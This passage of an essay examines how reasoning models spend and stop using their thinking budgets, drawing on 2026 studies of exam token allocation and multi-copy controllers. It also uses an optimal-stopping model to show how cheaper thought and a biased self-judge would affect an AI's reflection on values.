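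A model that gets a separate token budget for each question never has to consider opportunity cost. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* by setting exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition problems with a single token budget for the whole exam. The model saw all the questions and their point values at the start, and could skip, reorder or return to them.

Fan and colleagues tested seven models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The table shows how the number of tokens the models spent on a question correlated with its place in the exam, its difficulty and its point value.

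| Tokens spent, correlated with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models mostly spent their effort in the order the questions were presented. This is partly automatic, because a model that works in order and runs out of tokens will leave the later questions blank. But a good exam taker would avoid that when the later questions are worth more. Fan and colleagues put the hardest questions first and gave them the fewest points. The two strongest models still worked largely in order, and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

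The models also had trouble giving up on questions they were unlikely to get right. In one set of ten-question exams, they spent about 32 per cent of their reasoning tokens on questions that the same model had got wrong when it had up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. Telling the models to plan helped them reach more of the exam but didn't make them favour the valuable questions. For the five smaller models, the share of questions they worked on seriously in the longest exams rose from 40 to 54 per cent.

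With 20 questions, splitting the budget equally would have improved every model's score, by an average of 5 points. With five questions, the models' own allocation beat the equal split by 2.6 points. Fan and colleagues did not test people, and many students also start at the first question and run out of time. But people do respond to stakes in laboratory tasks and in chess. If the donor gave one of these models 20 moral questions and a single budget for all of them, the order of the questions would probably matter more than anything she wrote about their importance.

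### The two kinds of stopping side by side

| | A person | A reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price of thinking? | Her circumstances, since she gives up her own time and feels the effort | Developers and users, through token prices, limits and training rewards |
| What triggers the stop? | A deadline, fatigue, the wish for an answer, or a judgment that more thought won't help | A closing token, a token limit or a separate controller |
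| Does it respond to stakes? | Often, when the reward is clear | Hardly at all to the point values in Fan and colleagues' exams, though a user can raise the effort setting |
| Can thought resume later? | Yes, but she forgets things, and her values may have changed | Yes, if software saves the work and supplies it again |
| Can copies think in parallel? | No, though she can ask friends | Yes, but the copies share the same training |

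The donor spends her own time and effort on thinking, so she has some reason to notice when it stops being worthwhile. A model doesn't pay for its reasoning. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes how providers bill users for reasoning tokens as output.

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a controller that sends tasks to several copies of a model at once, saves their output, and then decides whether to request more work or stop. They compared it with a simpler controller that makes each decision in one step after rereading the whole history. One test was to rebuild a computer program from its documentation and from watching it run. With GPT-5.5, the simpler controller stopped after using about 18 per cent of its 1,200 allowed model calls and scored 63.7 per cent. The more elaborate one used most of its allowance and scored 71.5 per cent,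 so the simpler controller had stopped while there was still useful work to do.

Making more calls did not by itself improve results much. With Claude Opus 4.8, the simpler controller roughly doubled its calls from 376 to 768 as its allowance grew, but gained only 2.6 points. Running copies in parallel saves time but not computation. Ten copies that each write 1,000 tokens use as many tokens as one copy that writes 10,000.

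### Would cheaper thought carry reflection further?

People have limited time to think, while a machine can keep thinking for as long as someone pays for it. This would let machines take reflection on values much further than people can, but only if each step of thought costs less and improves the answer on average, and the system stops when the improvement is no longer worth the cost.

If all three hold, the benefit could be large. The moral views a thinker might examine can be modeled like the offers for Simon's house, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. If examining each view subtracts *c* = 0.02 from her final result, she does best to stop at the first view worth at least 1 − √(2*c*) = 0.8, which takes five views on average. If *c* falls a hundredfold, to 0.0002, the threshold rises to 0.98 and she examines an average of 50 views. Her average result, after the subtractions,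 rises from 0.80 to 0.98. The search grows only tenfold because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

The cost may not fall that far if a person still has to read the results. Suppose a tenth of the original 0.02 is the donor's own time and the rest is computing. Cutting the computing cost by a factor of 100 lowers the total only to 0.00218. The threshold is then about 0.93, and the search covers about 15 views instead of 50.

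For problems with answer keys, more steps usually help, but the gains diminish. *Exstill* reports DeepSeek's own figures for its V4.1-Flash model, whose average over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent when a higher effort setting made it write about 2.5 times as many tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that moving to higher effort often brings only small gains in accuracy. Small gains can be worthwhile if the extra thinking takes little enough time and computation. For questions about values, nobody has shown that more thinking helps on average, and Kraishan's tests showed no reliable drop in bias as models used more tokens. If reflection changes what the thinker cares about, whether the result is better or worse depends on which values are used to judge it.

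A model won't think for longer just because its tokens are cheaper. Claude used only a small part of the reasoning budget that Madur gave it, and a lower price presumably wouldn't change that unless someone retrained the model or changed its settings. If Hu and Wang are right that training determines how a model allocates its effort, the developer has to train the model to account for the lower price.

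### What a biased judge does to a longer search

The calculation also assumes that the thinker can tell how good each view is. The table shows the true net value she ends up with if she misjudges some views but keeps using the same two thresholds.

| How she judges each view | Cost 0.02, threshold 0.8 | Cost 0.0002, threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Rates every view 0.1 too high | 0.78 | 0.94 |
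| Gives full marks to one view in 20 that is worthless | 0.63 | 0.27 |

Overrating everything by the same amount does little harm. She stops a bit early, but easier thinking still helps her. The bias in the bottom row is much worse. At the lower threshold, 19 per cent of all views are sound and good enough to pass, and another 5 per cent are worthless but pass anyway, so about a fifth of the views she might accept are worthless. At the higher threshold, only 1.9 per cent are sound and good enough, but the same 5 per cent still pass, so nearly three quarters of the views she might accept are worthless. Easier thinking has made her worse off, because the higher threshold screens out most of the good views but none of the worthless ones she overrates.

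AI systems misjudge their own work. Dahal and colleagues measured how often a rating put a correct answer above an incorrect one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. On olympiad proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the confidence of the copy that wrote the proof scored 55 per cent, and the controller's verdict scored 88 per cent. They could measure this because the proofs had grades, which moral views don't have. A moral view that appeals to a model for bad reasons will probably appeal to all of its copies.

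A thinker who knew about the flaw in the bottom row could protect herself by lowering her threshold for stopping. Her best threshold would be about 0.67 with the higher penalty for thinking and 0.72 with the lower one, and her result after subtracting the penalty would equal the threshold in each case. Reducing the penalty a hundredfold would then lengthen her search only from 2.7 views to 3.2 and improve her result by about 0.06. Fixing the judge at the lower penalty would improve it by about 0.26.
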